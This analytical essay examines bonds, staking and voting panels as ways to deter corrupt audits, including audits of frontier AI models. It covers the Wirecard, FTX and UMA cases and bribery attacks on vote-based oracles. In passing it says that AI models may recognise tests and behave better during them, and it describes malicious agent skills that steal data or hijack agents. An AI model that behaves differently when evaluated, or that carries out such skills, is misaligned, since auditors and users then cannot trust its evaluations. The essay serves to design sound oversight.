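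Shavell is more hopeful about extending liability to a third party that has assets at stake and can control the person causing the risk. A large parent company might meet both conditions for an audit firm it owns. It would have reason to check the auditors' work, provided it didn't sell other services to their clients.

### Bonds that the client pays for

The client may be the only party rich enough to post a sufficient bond, but the auditor doesn't lose anything when the client's deposit is forfeited. If the client posts $450 million and loses it when someone proves corruption, that money counts as a penalty on the client, not as the auditor's bond. It can still prevent a bribe, because the honesty condition adds the two sides' losses together.

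A promise to reimburse the auditor has a similar effect. In the earlier example with a $10 million bond and no loss of reputation, if the maker agrees to repay the bond after a forfeiture, the inspector's minimum bribe falls from $2 million to zero and the maker's maximum falls from $90 million to $88 million. Their combined gain from corruption is unchanged, but the inspector no longer has any financial reason to refuse. This matters when the two never strike an explicit bargain, because an inspector who goes easy on the maker in the hope of future work considers only its own losses.

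American securities rules treat a client's promise to cover an auditor's liability for negligence as a threat to the auditor's independence. Ho's *Securities Regulator Charges Accounting Firm Prager Metis with Widespread Auditor Violations* quotes the SEC's long-standing view that such an indemnity removes or greatly weakens "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration". The SEC accused Prager Metis of including indemnity clauses in its contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations between 2017 and 2020. A new partner warned senior colleagues about the clauses in January 2019, but the firm then signed 51 more contracts with them.

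Prager Metis replied that the clauses came from an old template, that it had never tried to enforce them, and that the SEC did not claim they had affected the quality of its audits. It later settled this case too, for $1 million in penalties and $205,000 in repaid gains and interest. The companies involved had paid it more than $3 million in fees, so the settlement came to less than half of those fees.

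How much the auditor can lose depends less on where the bond money came from than on who would get it back. If the maker paid the auditor a very large fee and the auditor posted that fee as its bond, the auditor could lose the whole fee, because it would have kept the money if it had been honest. If the money would have gone back to the maker, the auditor loses nothing.

### What a large bond costs

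Even an auditor that could raise $450 million would have to pay for the use of it. Suppose its investors want a return of 12% a year and the bond's holder pays 4% interest on the deposit. The auditor has to make up the other 8%, or $36 million a year. Suppose also a 2% chance that the auditor wrongly loses the bond over an honest approval, perhaps because a safe product fails for an unrelated reason and a judge misreads the evidence. That adds an expected loss of $9 million. The fee therefore has to include $45 million for the bond, when the audit might otherwise have cost $2 million.

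| Bond | Cost of holding it for a year | Expected wrongful forfeiture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.8m | $0.2m | $1m |
| $250m | $20m | $5m | $25m |
| $450m | $36m | $9m | $45m |
| $950m | $76m | $19m | $95m |

These rates are illustrative, but the cost grows with the client's gain whatever the rates are. At a one-in-five chance of punishment, each extra dollar of gain requires five more dollars of bond, which cost 50 cents. At one in ten, the sufficient bond is $950 million and costs $95 million, nearly all of the $100 million the approval is worth. A maker with a perfectly safe product would have to pay that too. If evidence of corruption takes three years to emerge, the holder has to keep the bond for three years, and the $450 million bond costs $117 million.

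A higher fee may persuade an auditor to take the job, but if the fee is paid whatever the auditor decides, it gives the auditor no reason to approve a product. Approval carries a 2% chance of losing $450 million and refusal carries none, so the auditor is on average $9 million better off refusing, even when it believes the product is safe. Paying it an extra $9 million for each approval would remove that bias but would also reward false approvals, so the bond would have to rise by another $45 million. The holder could instead penalise unjustified refusals, but it may be hard to show that a product was safe if it never goes on sale. Some of the pressure to approve safe products has to come from clients, who will avoid an auditor known for refusing them.

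Other auditors will leave the market or never enter it. Shavell makes this objection to rules that require a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars of damage, but if accidents are rare, its expected damage might be only $100,000. Requiring every operator to have $2 million in assets would exclude some who would willingly pay the $100,000 and run the plant with reasonable care. A bond of several hundred million dollars would exclude small specialist auditors in the same way, however competent and honest they were. Koivula and Tlaie say that many of the organisations that assess AI systems are relatively small.

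A large bond could drive away the better auditors if those who understood the danger stayed out and those who underestimated it did not. Something similar happened with FTX, although no bond had deterred the other firms. According to the SEC's complaint, FTX had failed to find a firm willing to audit it before it met Prager Metis, and the partner who took the work lacked basic knowledge of the industry.

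## Estimating whether a false verdict is caught and punished

The inspector needs a $450 million bond because the chance of punishment is only one in five. Three things have to happen before a corrupt verdict costs anyone money. The product has to fail in a way that outsiders notice, someone has to prove that the inspector knew it was unsafe, and there has to be something left to collect when the case ends. If the first two chances are 50% each and the third is 80%, then

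q = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

The second figure is the chance of proof once a failure has come to light, and the third is the chance of collecting once there is proof. Estimating the second figure from all false approvals, including those nobody questioned, would count the hidden failures twice and make q too low.

The table below changes one factor at a time and keeps the $100 million gain and the maker's $50 million penalty.

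| Change | Visibility | Proof | Collection | q | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | $450m |
| Failures harder to see | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | $950m |
| Failures easier to see | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | $228m |
| Corruption harder to prove | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | $2,450m |
| Corruption easier to prove | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | $228m |
| Penalties harder to collect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | $950m |
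| Penalties certain to be collected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | $350m |

Halving any factor has the same effect on the required bond, but improving the low factors can reduce it more. Perfect collection would reduce the bond by only $100 million, whereas certain proof would reduce it by $250 million. Errors in estimating the chances also matter more when the chances are small. Someone who assumes a 50% chance of proof when the true chance is 10% will set the bond $2 billion too low.

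### Whether anyone notices the failure

A list of known cases can't show how often wrongdoing is caught, because it leaves out the wrongdoing that stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) address this by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After Andersen collapsed, these companies came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that were already under way. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much usually stays hidden. The economists conclude that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with estimates from 29% to 52% depending on the measure of misconduct. Even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true share may be lower. If a false verdict has a one-third chance of coming to light, the inspector's bond would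 have to be $700 million.

An unsafe product may be harder to spot than a fraud, because it can be dangerous for years without hurting anyone. If it has a 5% chance of causing visible harm each year, there is only a 40% chance that it will have caused any after ten years. At 20% a year, the chance is 49% after three years. Someone also has to trace the harm to the defect, which is difficult if the product only makes a common kind of accident slightly more frequent.

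The estimate should also account for who would speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than on the obvious candidates (investors, auditors and the SEC, for example). People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward, while concern for reputation had little effect except on journalists covering large cases. When an audit is confidential, the people with access may be a few employees of the auditor and the client, most of whom would lose by speaking up.

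A client also knows more about its own defects than whoever sets the bond does. Suppose that half of all defects always surface and the other half never do, and that the maker and inspector can tell which kind they have. A $200 million bond would be enough for a defect that always surfaces, because the chance of punishment is 40%, but no bond would be enough for one that never surfaces, because the chance is zero. The average defect still has a 50% chance of surfacing, but corrupt offers will come mostly from clients whose defects are likely to stay hidden, so the average overstates the risk that those clients and their auditors take.

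### Proving that the auditor knew

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. Its auditor was EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. A German parliamentary paper, *Zur Rolle der Wirtschaftsprüfer im Wirecard-Skandal*, notes in its preface that EY approved the accounts without reservations for every year from 2009 to 2018. Prosecutors date the fraud back to 2014.

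In March 2017 EY twice warned Wirecard that it might qualify its audit opinion, the second time on 29 March. On 5 April it issued a clean opinion. City AM's *German regulator suspects EY knowingly issued ‘factually inaccurate’ Wirecard audit* reports that in 2020 Apas, the German audit regulator, found it hard to believe that EY had resolved its doubts so quickly, suspected that partners knew the audit was wrong, and reported the firm to prosecutors.

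Apas examined working papers, messages and witness accounts. On 31 March 2023, almost six years after the opinion that had made it suspicious, it found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. Apas, whose English name is the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), reported that it fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed ones.

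The decision left open whether EY acted negligently or with intent, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). A year later, people with direct knowledge of the investigation said Apas considered the audits at least negligent, and in some cases grossly so, but had not established criminal intent. EY was relieved, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024), because without intent its liability in a civil case would stop at €4 million, whereas a finding of intent could have exposed it to unlimited claims. Wirecard's administrator and former shareholders are seeking billions from EY.

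EY may simply have done its work badly, and it has said it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner. But if EY had posted a bond that it would lose only for giving a knowingly false opinion, Apas's findings would not have cost it any of the bond, even after a famous collapse and a long investigation.

The courts may still reach a different view. In December 2025, more than five years after the insolvency, Germany's highest civil court ordered EY to open its files to Wirecard's administrator, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. In October 2026 the same court ruled that investors could not pursue EY through their joint test case, though they can still sue it separately, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). In Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the lead investor's lawyers say the court indicated that EY would be liable only for intentional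 harm. They call the evidence against EY overwhelming and hope to finish all the cases in 2027. Even the criminal trial of Wirecard's managers has taken four years, with a verdict planned for 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026).

An estimate of the chance of proof should count only findings that an auditor knew its verdict was false, not findings of negligence. EY has so far faced only findings of negligence, and the SEC charged FTX's auditor with negligence too. Two famous cases are too few to give a percentage, and it's possible that neither auditor was corrupt, but the cases don't support a figure as high as 50%.

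A bond could also cover gross negligence, which is easier to prove. Suppose this raised the chance of proof to 90%, so that the inspector's bond could fall to $228 million, but also raised an honest inspector's chance of losing it from 2% to 10%. At the 8% annual cost of capital used earlier, the bond would cost about $41 million a year instead of $45 million. The saving is small because honest inspectors would forfeit their bonds five times as often.

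### When honest auditors disagree about a model

A false approval is good evidence of corruption only if honest auditors rarely make the same mistake. Suppose one auditor in a hundred would knowingly approve an unsafe product, and the other 99 would approve one only by mistake. The table shows the probability that a false approval is corrupt. It also shows how strong any further evidence, such as a suspicious message, must be to make corruption the more probable explanation. Strength here means how many times more likely the evidence is if the auditor is corrupt than if the auditor is honest.

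| Honest auditors' error rate on unsafe products | Chance that a false approval is corrupt | Strength of further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | None |
| 5% | 17% | 5 times likelier |
| 40% | 2.5% | 40 times likelier |

Nobody knows the error rate for evaluations of frontier AI models, but there are reasons to think it is high. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators consider the science far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, says results vary more as testing moves from a single model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together. Models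 may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and honestly reach opposite verdicts.

A corrupt auditor would have other innocent explanations for a false verdict. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model or the software around it. They also grade audits by how much confidence the results justify. In the lower grades, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and only the highest grade, which is not yet feasible, would rule out serious deception by the developer. An auditor accused of selling an approval can therefore plausibly claim that the developer misled it.

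An auditor could also blame a false verdict on lack of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio was right to disclose the shortfall, but if an auditor approved a dangerous model after four days, a court would struggle to tell whether it had hidden a defect or had no time to find one.

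Evaluations are still useful. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a goal beyond the task. An auditor's conduct can be easy to check even when the model is hard to judge. If the bond's terms specify which tests the auditor must run, on which version of the model and for how long, saved records can prove a breach. If the auditor promises only to confirm that a model is "acceptably safe", a judge has almost nothing to compare with the auditor's work.

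Precise terms can let a developer learn the tests in advance and prepare its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard, reproducible process, but they also want auditors to choose their own methods and guard against this kind of preparation. An auditor with that freedom can sell its client an easy set of tests and still report every result truthfully. The bond could also cover the choice of tests, but then the judge would again have to decide whether the auditor was corrupt or had used poor judgement.

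### Whether there is still a bond to take

If EY had posted a three-year bond with its April 2017 opinion, the holder would have returned the money in April 2020, about two months before Wirecard became insolvent. The holder has to keep a bond for as long as a failure may take to appear, and preferably until any resulting case is over.

Suppose that visible failures of the maker's product are spread evenly over the five years after approval, and that proving each one takes another two years. A holder that returns the bond after three years can take it only for failures that appear in the first year, a fifth of the total. If the chance of collecting the maker's own penalty stays at 80%, the inspector's bond would have to be $1.8 billion.

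If the holder could freeze the bond when someone makes a credible accusation, it could act on failures from all three years, and a $600 million bond would be enough. If it also kept the bond for five years, it could act on all failures, and $360 million would be enough. Both arrangements would cost the inspector more than $150 million at the rates used earlier, for an approval worth $100 million to the maker. The freezing power needs a safeguard, since a client could otherwise use a baseless accusation to lock up an honest auditor's money.

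Delay weakens penalties outside the bond too. If the maker discounts future payments at 10% a year, a $50 million fine due in six years deters it no more than a $28 million fine today. Regulators can't always work faster. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, reports in its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) that half of its cases met its two-year target, down from 90% a year earlier.

The people responsible for a false verdict may move beyond the regulator's reach before their cases end. Apas began proceedings against twelve individual auditors over Wirecard, but seven of them handed in their licences, which by law ended the cases against them. In Ireland, the firm that audited a Wirecard subsidiary had ceased trading by the time the regulator acted. IAASA's *Public Notice Tony Kelly* (2023) records a fine of €19,500 for the partner who had signed the reports. EY is still solvent, but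 the investors' lawyers accuse it of moving money out of their reach since early 2024, which they call "capital flight". The terms of a bond should therefore let the holder take the money even after the auditor has closed or given up its licence.

No bond terms would help if a catastrophe left no working court and no holder able to pay. The failure would be obvious and the auditor's guilt might be too, but the chance of collection would be zero, so q would be zero whatever the other two factors were. Under the formula, no finite bond would then be large enough. The auditor might still refuse the bribe out of fear for its staff and their families, but it would have that fear without a bond.

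An average chance of collection can hide this problem. Suppose one in five visible failures would be a catastrophe of this kind, and the holder could always collect after the other four. The chance of collection would then be 80%, as in the inspector's case, and $450 million would look sufficient. But an inspector who found a defect that could only end in catastrophe would have no reason to fear losing the bond. To deter a false approval of that defect, someone would have to discover the corruption before the harm occurred, perhaps through a repeat audit.

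Lesser disasters can also make a bond worthless. A bond made up of shares in the client would lose its value just when the holder needed to take it, and an insurer's guarantee might fail if the same disaster bankrupted the insurer. The holder should therefore keep the bond in assets that the client's failure is unlikely to damage.

### Who decides that the bond is lost

These estimates all assume that someone is willing to enforce the penalty. An auditor that could veto the forfeiture of its own bond would risk nothing, and a client that could order the forfeiture could use that power to threaten the auditor. The enforcer therefore has to be independent of both, and neither should control its budget, its appointments or its staff's future employment. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) find in *Too Late to Slash* that forfeiture deters little when those it would punish control its enforcement.

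The enforcer's staff also need to have no private stake in the outcome. Ralf Bose, the head of Apas, bought Wirecard shares on 28 April 2020 and sold them at a loss on 20 May. During those weeks his agency turned its preliminary review of EY's audits into a full investigation, according to Accounting Today's *Audit regulator who bought Wirecard shares faces scrutiny*. A finding against EY could have hurt the share price, so he had a financial reason to prefer a slower inquiry, whether or not it influenced him. The government office that houses Apas removed him from his duties, although Reuters reported that there was no evidence he had broken any rules.

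Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. Such a body could also rule on bonds, as long as AI developers and their auditors did not control its funding.

The enforcer needs enough expertise to recognise an honest mistake, and most people with that expertise work in the profession they would be judging. Three of the five members of the Apas panel that decided the EY case were auditors, and the other two were qualified to be judges. Auditors may understand a difficult decision better than a judge, but they may excuse a colleague too readily. The German system limits that risk by allowing appeals from the regulator to the ordinary courts, though this adds further delay.

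## Checking panels and stake-weighted votes

When no single auditor can post a large enough bond, several might cover it between them. Suppose a regulator replaces the inspector with a panel of five, each with a $10 million bond, and licenses the product if at least three vote to approve it. The bonds total $50 million, but with a one-in-five chance of punishment, each inspector expects to lose only $2 million by selling a vote. The maker, which can afford $90 million, could therefore buy three votes for about $6 million, or all five for about $10 million if approval had to be unanimous.

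Blockchain designers define the cost of corruption as the least an attacker must spend or lose to get a false result, and the profit from corruption as what that result earns. A system is safe if the cost is at least as large as the profit. Here, the cost under majority rule is $6 million. The total stake is a poor guide to this cost because it is more than eight times as large. Splitting a $50 million bond among five inspectors who decide by majority makes corruption cheaper, since a single inspector with the whole bond would want $10 million for a false approval.

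### What a panel adds

According to *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of payment systems for AI agents, each bond has to exceed g/(tq), where g is the gain from a false approval, t is the number of votes it needs and q is the chance of punishment. For the maker's $100 million gain and three votes, each inspector's bond has to exceed $167 million. The maker's own $50 million penalty reduces this amount slightly, as it did for a single inspector.

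| Votes needed | Price of approval with $10m bonds | Smallest sufficient bond per inspector | Total bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | $2m | $450m | $450m |
| 3 of 5 | $6m | $150m | $750m |
| 4 of 5 | $8m | $112.5m | $562.5m |
| 5 of 5 | $10m | $90m | $450m |

A panel lets several smaller firms jointly post a bond that none could post alone, but it doesn't reduce the total bond required. Majority rule increases that total, because the maker can ignore the bonds of any inspectors whose votes it doesn't need.

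The formula applies to a panel drawn at random from a pool, with a separate bond for each job. It also requires that none of the forfeited money go back to the conspirators. If forfeited bonds went to the inspectors who voted against approval, the maker could bribe three inspectors to approve and secretly pay a fourth to vote against and collect a share of the money.

A plot with three inspectors is harder to keep secret than a plot with one. If each bribed inspector had a separate 10% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of punishment would rise from 20% to about 42%, and three votes would cost $12.5 million. The maker would still be willing to pay about $79 million. The maker also has to find three inspectors who will sell their votes. If one inspector in five would report the offer, the maker would succeed with all three only about half the time.

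Panels are better at catching mistakes than at preventing bribery. If each of five honest inspectors wrongly approves 5% of unsafe products, and their errors are independent, a majority will wrongly approve only about 0.1%. Corruption also becomes easier to prove, because a false approval by such a panel is unlikely to be an honest mistake. But if each inspector wrongly approves 40% of unsafe products, a majority will still wrongly approve about 32%. Inspectors who use the same tests will also tend to miss the same defects.

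### Paying voters to agree

Blockchain systems that settle disputed facts by vote have nothing to check the answers against, so they pay voters who agree with the majority, and some also penalise those who don't. The designers expect voters to choose the true answer because it is the most obvious one for strangers to agree on. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) likens this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces that others will pick.

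*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how a bribe can exploit these payments. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, credits the attack to Andrew Miller. Suppose a thousand voters have to say whether a product is safe, when in fact it is unsafe. Each voter will earn $100 for agreeing with the majority. The maker promises $101 to anyone who votes "safe", but only if the majority votes "unsafe".

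| A voter's choice | Payment if most others vote "unsafe" | Payment if most others vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | $100 | $0 |
| "Safe", without the promise | $0 | $100 |
| "Safe", with the promise | $101 | $100 |

Once the maker has made the promise, a voter earns more by voting "safe", however the others vote. If all the voters choose the vote that pays more, the majority votes "safe" and the maker owes nothing.

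Deposits make the attack harder. Buterin describes a scheme by Paul Sztorc in which voters in the minority lose part of a deposit, and lose more of it the closer the vote. If each voter stood to lose $10,000, the maker would have to promise each of them a little over $10,100. It would still pay nothing if the bribe worked, so the deposit mainly limits the attack to people who can show they have that much money.

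The free bribe works because the system rewards or punishes voters according to the result of their own vote. A bond that an auditor loses only after proof of corruption is less vulnerable to it. An inspector who helps pass a false approval still has a one-in-five chance of losing $10 million, and a promise that pays nothing after a successful vote doesn't compensate him for that risk.

### Close votes, counter-bribes and credibility

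Buterin's table assumes that no single vote decides the result. DanielVarga (2015), a user of the forum LessWrong, restated the attack as a game for 99 players, and a commenter found a gap in the argument. Each player earns 10 points for siding with the majority and loses 1 if the attacker wins. The attacker promises his supporters 11 points if he loses. When the other 98 players split evenly, a player who opposes the attacker earns 10 points, while one who supports him makes him win and gets only 9. A result of 50 to 49 against the attacker is stable because nobody could gain by switching.

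Buterin replied in the comments that a large crowd could never keep such a fine balance because there would be too much confusion and error. He prefers to treat each voter's chance of deciding the result as zero. That is reasonable for thousands of strangers, but not for a panel of five. If each of the other four inspectors is equally likely to vote either way, the fifth casts the deciding vote 37.5% of the time.

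Voters could even profit from the bribe by agreeing that 51% of them will oppose the attacker and 49% will support him. The attacker would then lose and have to pay the 49%. But each voter would rather be in the group that collects the bribe, and if enough of them switch, the attacker wins without paying. Buterin concludes that nobody has yet found a reliable way to coordinate such a defence.

A briber can also offer more for a vote that decides the result. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that such a briber may control a committee at almost no cost. Suppose all five inspectors lose their bonds if someone proves that the approval was corrupt, regardless of how each of them voted. The maker offers each inspector $2.1 million for approving if his vote decides the result, and $1,000 if it doesn't. An inspector with the deciding vote gains $100,000 by approving,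 because the bribe exceeds his expected loss of $2 million. An inspector whose vote doesn't change the result gains $1,000 by approving, because he can't save his bond by refusing. All five therefore approve, no single vote is decisive, and the maker pays $5,000 in total.

If only the inspectors who voted to approve can lose their bonds, each must be paid at least $2 million to approve, even when his vote doesn't change the outcome, and the price of a majority returns to $6 million. A panel's bond terms should therefore spare dissenters, so someone has to record how each inspector voted.

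That record would also help the maker check that the inspectors it had bribed kept their word. Keeping votes secret makes this harder, but a published total can still reveal them if some votes count for more than others. If three voters hold 50, 30 and 20 tokens, a result of 70 to 30 shows how each voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) analyses bribes in weighted votes where the payment depends on the outcome of the count. A bribe's expected value to a voter is its size multiplied by a margin that depends on the condition for payment, so a condition that doubles the margin lets the briber offer half as much.

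Voters also have to believe the briber will pay. Buterin suggests the briber could assure them with a software-enforced contract, a trusted escrow agent or his reputation. An anonymous attacker may not mind publicising such an offer to thousands of token holders, but a company that needs a licence would have to make its offer secretly, which is easier with five inspectors than with thousands of voters.

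The people who would lose from a false result may also bid against the attacker. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that an attacker whose bribe fails owes money to everyone who voted for him, which could be almost half the voters. With a thousand voters and a promise of $101 each, he would owe about $50,000, and each new bid would increase that amount. A commenter cites the takeover battle between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal, in which both sides apparently made shareholders offers of this kind.

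This defence works best for bets, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A false approval mostly harms customers who each have little at stake or don't yet know they are in danger, so there may be nobody to make a counter-offer. A rival manufacturer might make one, but it would be just as willing to bid against a deserved approval.

### UMA's votes on Polymarket bets

Polymarket, a platform where people bet on future events, uses this kind of vote to settle disputes. Someone who proposes a result typically posts a $750 bond. The result stands unless a challenger posts an equal bond. Disputes can then go to people who hold and stake a digital token called UMA. Their votes count in proportion to their tokens, a result needs 65% of the vote, and voters in the minority pay a penalty. A Polymarket spokeswoman said 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote.

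In March 2025 UMA's voters settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market's trading volume was about $7 million. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the voters confirmed "yes" although the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. A single participant cast 25% of the votes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. That share was not enough to win alone, and it doesn't prove bribery. But a large holder who votes early and visibly can give others a reason to follow, because voters in the minority lose money.

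Relatively few people need to cooperate to control a vote. The 2025 survey of prediction markets found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%. A Wall Street Journal analysis, which Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. It linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. Such a voter can profit from a corrupt vote without being bribed.

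Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and attributes the complaints to traders who lost money. One voter, who goes by "Scout", told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes he was voting on. He denied any manipulation and argued that voters without a bet spent "five minutes max" on research. His defence is self-serving, but someone with nothing at stake does have little reason to study the evidence closely.

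Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much value UMA's tokens can protect. For 3,029 disputed markets, they used the total value of open bets to estimate what an attacker could gain. In 24 markets, fewer than 1%, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. In the rest, those tokens were worth at least as much as the possible gain, but a corrupt majority would not necessarily lose them. UMA has no independent review that could take them away after a successful attack, although Polymarket has overruled UMA's decisions in rare cases.

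The main financial deterrent for a winning majority is that the token may lose value once people stop trusting it. If a voter with $20 million of tokens makes $5 million from a false result, he loses money overall only if the price falls by more than a quarter. A lower price would also make the next attack cheaper, according to the prediction-market survey.

### Raising the price of a majority

Chainlink, whose network supplies blockchains with outside data such as prices, has proposed making the cost of bribing a panel rise faster than the number of members. In *Chainlink 2.0 Super-Linear Staking*, any member can raise an alarm about a false result, and a separate body then reviews the result. If that body agrees that it is false, the corrupt members lose their stakes, and all the money goes to the member who raised the alarm and ranks highest in a random order published in advance. Since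 any member could collect the whole reward if those ahead of them stayed silent, an attacker has to pay each member at least that much.

If n inspectors each stake d, a corrupt majority forfeits at least dn/2. Buying everyone's silence then costs at least n times as much, or dn²/2. For five inspectors staking $10 million each, that minimum is $125 million, compared with $6 million for the ordinary panel. Ten inspectors would raise the minimum to $500 million, although their bonds would total only $100 million.

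A bribery cost of $125 million would be enough to stop the maker, but the formula assumes that every justified alarm succeeds. If the reviewers upheld only one in five, a $25 million reward would be worth $5 million on average to each inspector, and the maker could buy the silence of all five for $25 million. Chainlink would leave the review to organisations that depend on its data, and would give them cryptographic proof of what the original source had reported. Unlike a price, the safety of a product has no original source. The formula also assumes that the inspectors are independent, since anyone who secretly controlled all five could keep them silent without paying a bribe.

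Liu and colleagues add an appeal to the kind of vote UMA uses. Voters' stakes stay locked after the result while anyone who disagrees can post a bond and ask for a review. If the reviewers find the result false, they take the stakes of those who voted for it and compensate the people who lost money, although the original payouts stand. The system accepts a dispute only if its voters have staked at least the possible gain divided by the share of votes needed to win. A $6.5 million gain and a 65% threshold therefore require $10 million in stakes, so that any winning coalition risks at least $6.5 million. The same money can't count in full towards two disputes, so a voter with $1 million could back either of two disputes with $600,000, but not both at once.

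Stakes protect a result only if their owners take part, so the system also pays voters for checking. In a simulation based on past disputes, the total reward needed was no more than about $480 for 99% of the markets that had enough stake behind them, even if checking took an average of about 20 minutes. The security guarantee still assumes that someone appeals against every manipulated result and that the reviewers always decide correctly. If corrupt voters lost their stakes in only one case in five, the dispute in the example would need $50 million in stakes.

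STAKESURE, a design for blockchains by Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), uses forfeited stakes as insurance. Users buy cover in advance, and if validators corrupt the ledger, the insured users are compensated from the validators' stakes. The amount of cover users buy also indicates how much stake the system needs. Compensation protects users better than destroying the stakes would, but validators lose the same amount either way, so the deterrent is no stronger. The fund can't pay out more than the stakes it holds, which would be a serious limit if a panel with $50 million staked approved a product that caused billions of dollars of damage. Injured customers would also have to wait for proof of corruption.

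More rounds of voting don't solve the problem by themselves. Buterin considers a system in which each round decides who deserved a reward in the previous round. If voters expect an attacker to win a later round, they already have a reason to side with him, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one. A commenter on *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* is more optimistic about appeals in which the winning voters share a fixed sum. Some voters would then have reason to force another round, hoping that the attacker would run out of money and have to pay the bribes he had promised.

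In Buterin's *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), a system's users can overrule its voters. Anyone who believes a result is false can put down a large deposit and split the system into two versions, each with its own token. One version keeps the original result, the other adopts the opposite one, and each penalises the voters who disagreed with it. If users abandon the false version, its tokens become nearly worthless. In Buterin's example, someone who votes honestly against a corrupt majority and is the only one to raise the alarm earns 55 times the ordinary reward.

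The split works only if users recognise the truthful version and prefer it. Users could check the temperature in San Francisco, Buterin's example, but an audit of a frontier AI model may rest on confidential evidence. They would then have to decide which group of auditors to trust, and Buterin accepts that his scheme is essentially a formal version of a reputation system.

### Staked auditors of AI skills

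*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies staking to audits of "skills", the packages of instructions and software tools that AI agents can load. A malicious skill can steal data or take control of the agent's actions. Under the paper's system, SIGIL, at least five auditors stake credits and examine each skill before publication. The skill passes if auditors with about 60% of the voting weight call it safe. An auditor's weight depends on its record, so a rich attacker can't gain votes just by staking more. Auditors forfeit twice the base fee if they vote against the final result or approve a skill that later proves malicious.

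Shen and colleagues conclude that honest auditing is the only stable outcome in a single round, even if developers offer bribes. Their proof considers one auditor and assumes that the other 19 vote truthfully and that the bribe is smaller than the forfeiture. An auditor who takes the bribe can't change the result and loses more than it gains, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. They acknowledge that they assume an honest majority, but a rich developer would try to bribe most of the auditors.

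Bribing a majority of the panel could be cheap, judging by the figures in their simulation, where each auditor's fee is 0.56 credits and the forfeiture is 1.12. If five auditors have equal weight, three votes are enough to approve a skill. Three bribed auditors would then collect their fees as members of the majority, while the two honest auditors would forfeit part of their stakes. Even if someone later proved that the skill was malicious, the three would forfeit only 3.36 credits between them. The developer would have paid 2.8 credits for the audit. Each bribed auditor would also lose 30 reputation points out of a maximum of 1,000, which would cut a top auditor's later fees by about 3% until it earned the points back.

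SIGIL bases the forfeiture on the audit fee, which depends on the length of the skill. A short skill that steals passwords from thousands of people therefore puts less of the auditors' money at risk than a long, harmless one. By the formula for panels, each auditor should have about $1.7 million at stake if a malicious skill would earn its developer $1 million, approval requires three votes, and one corrupt approval in five leads to punishment.

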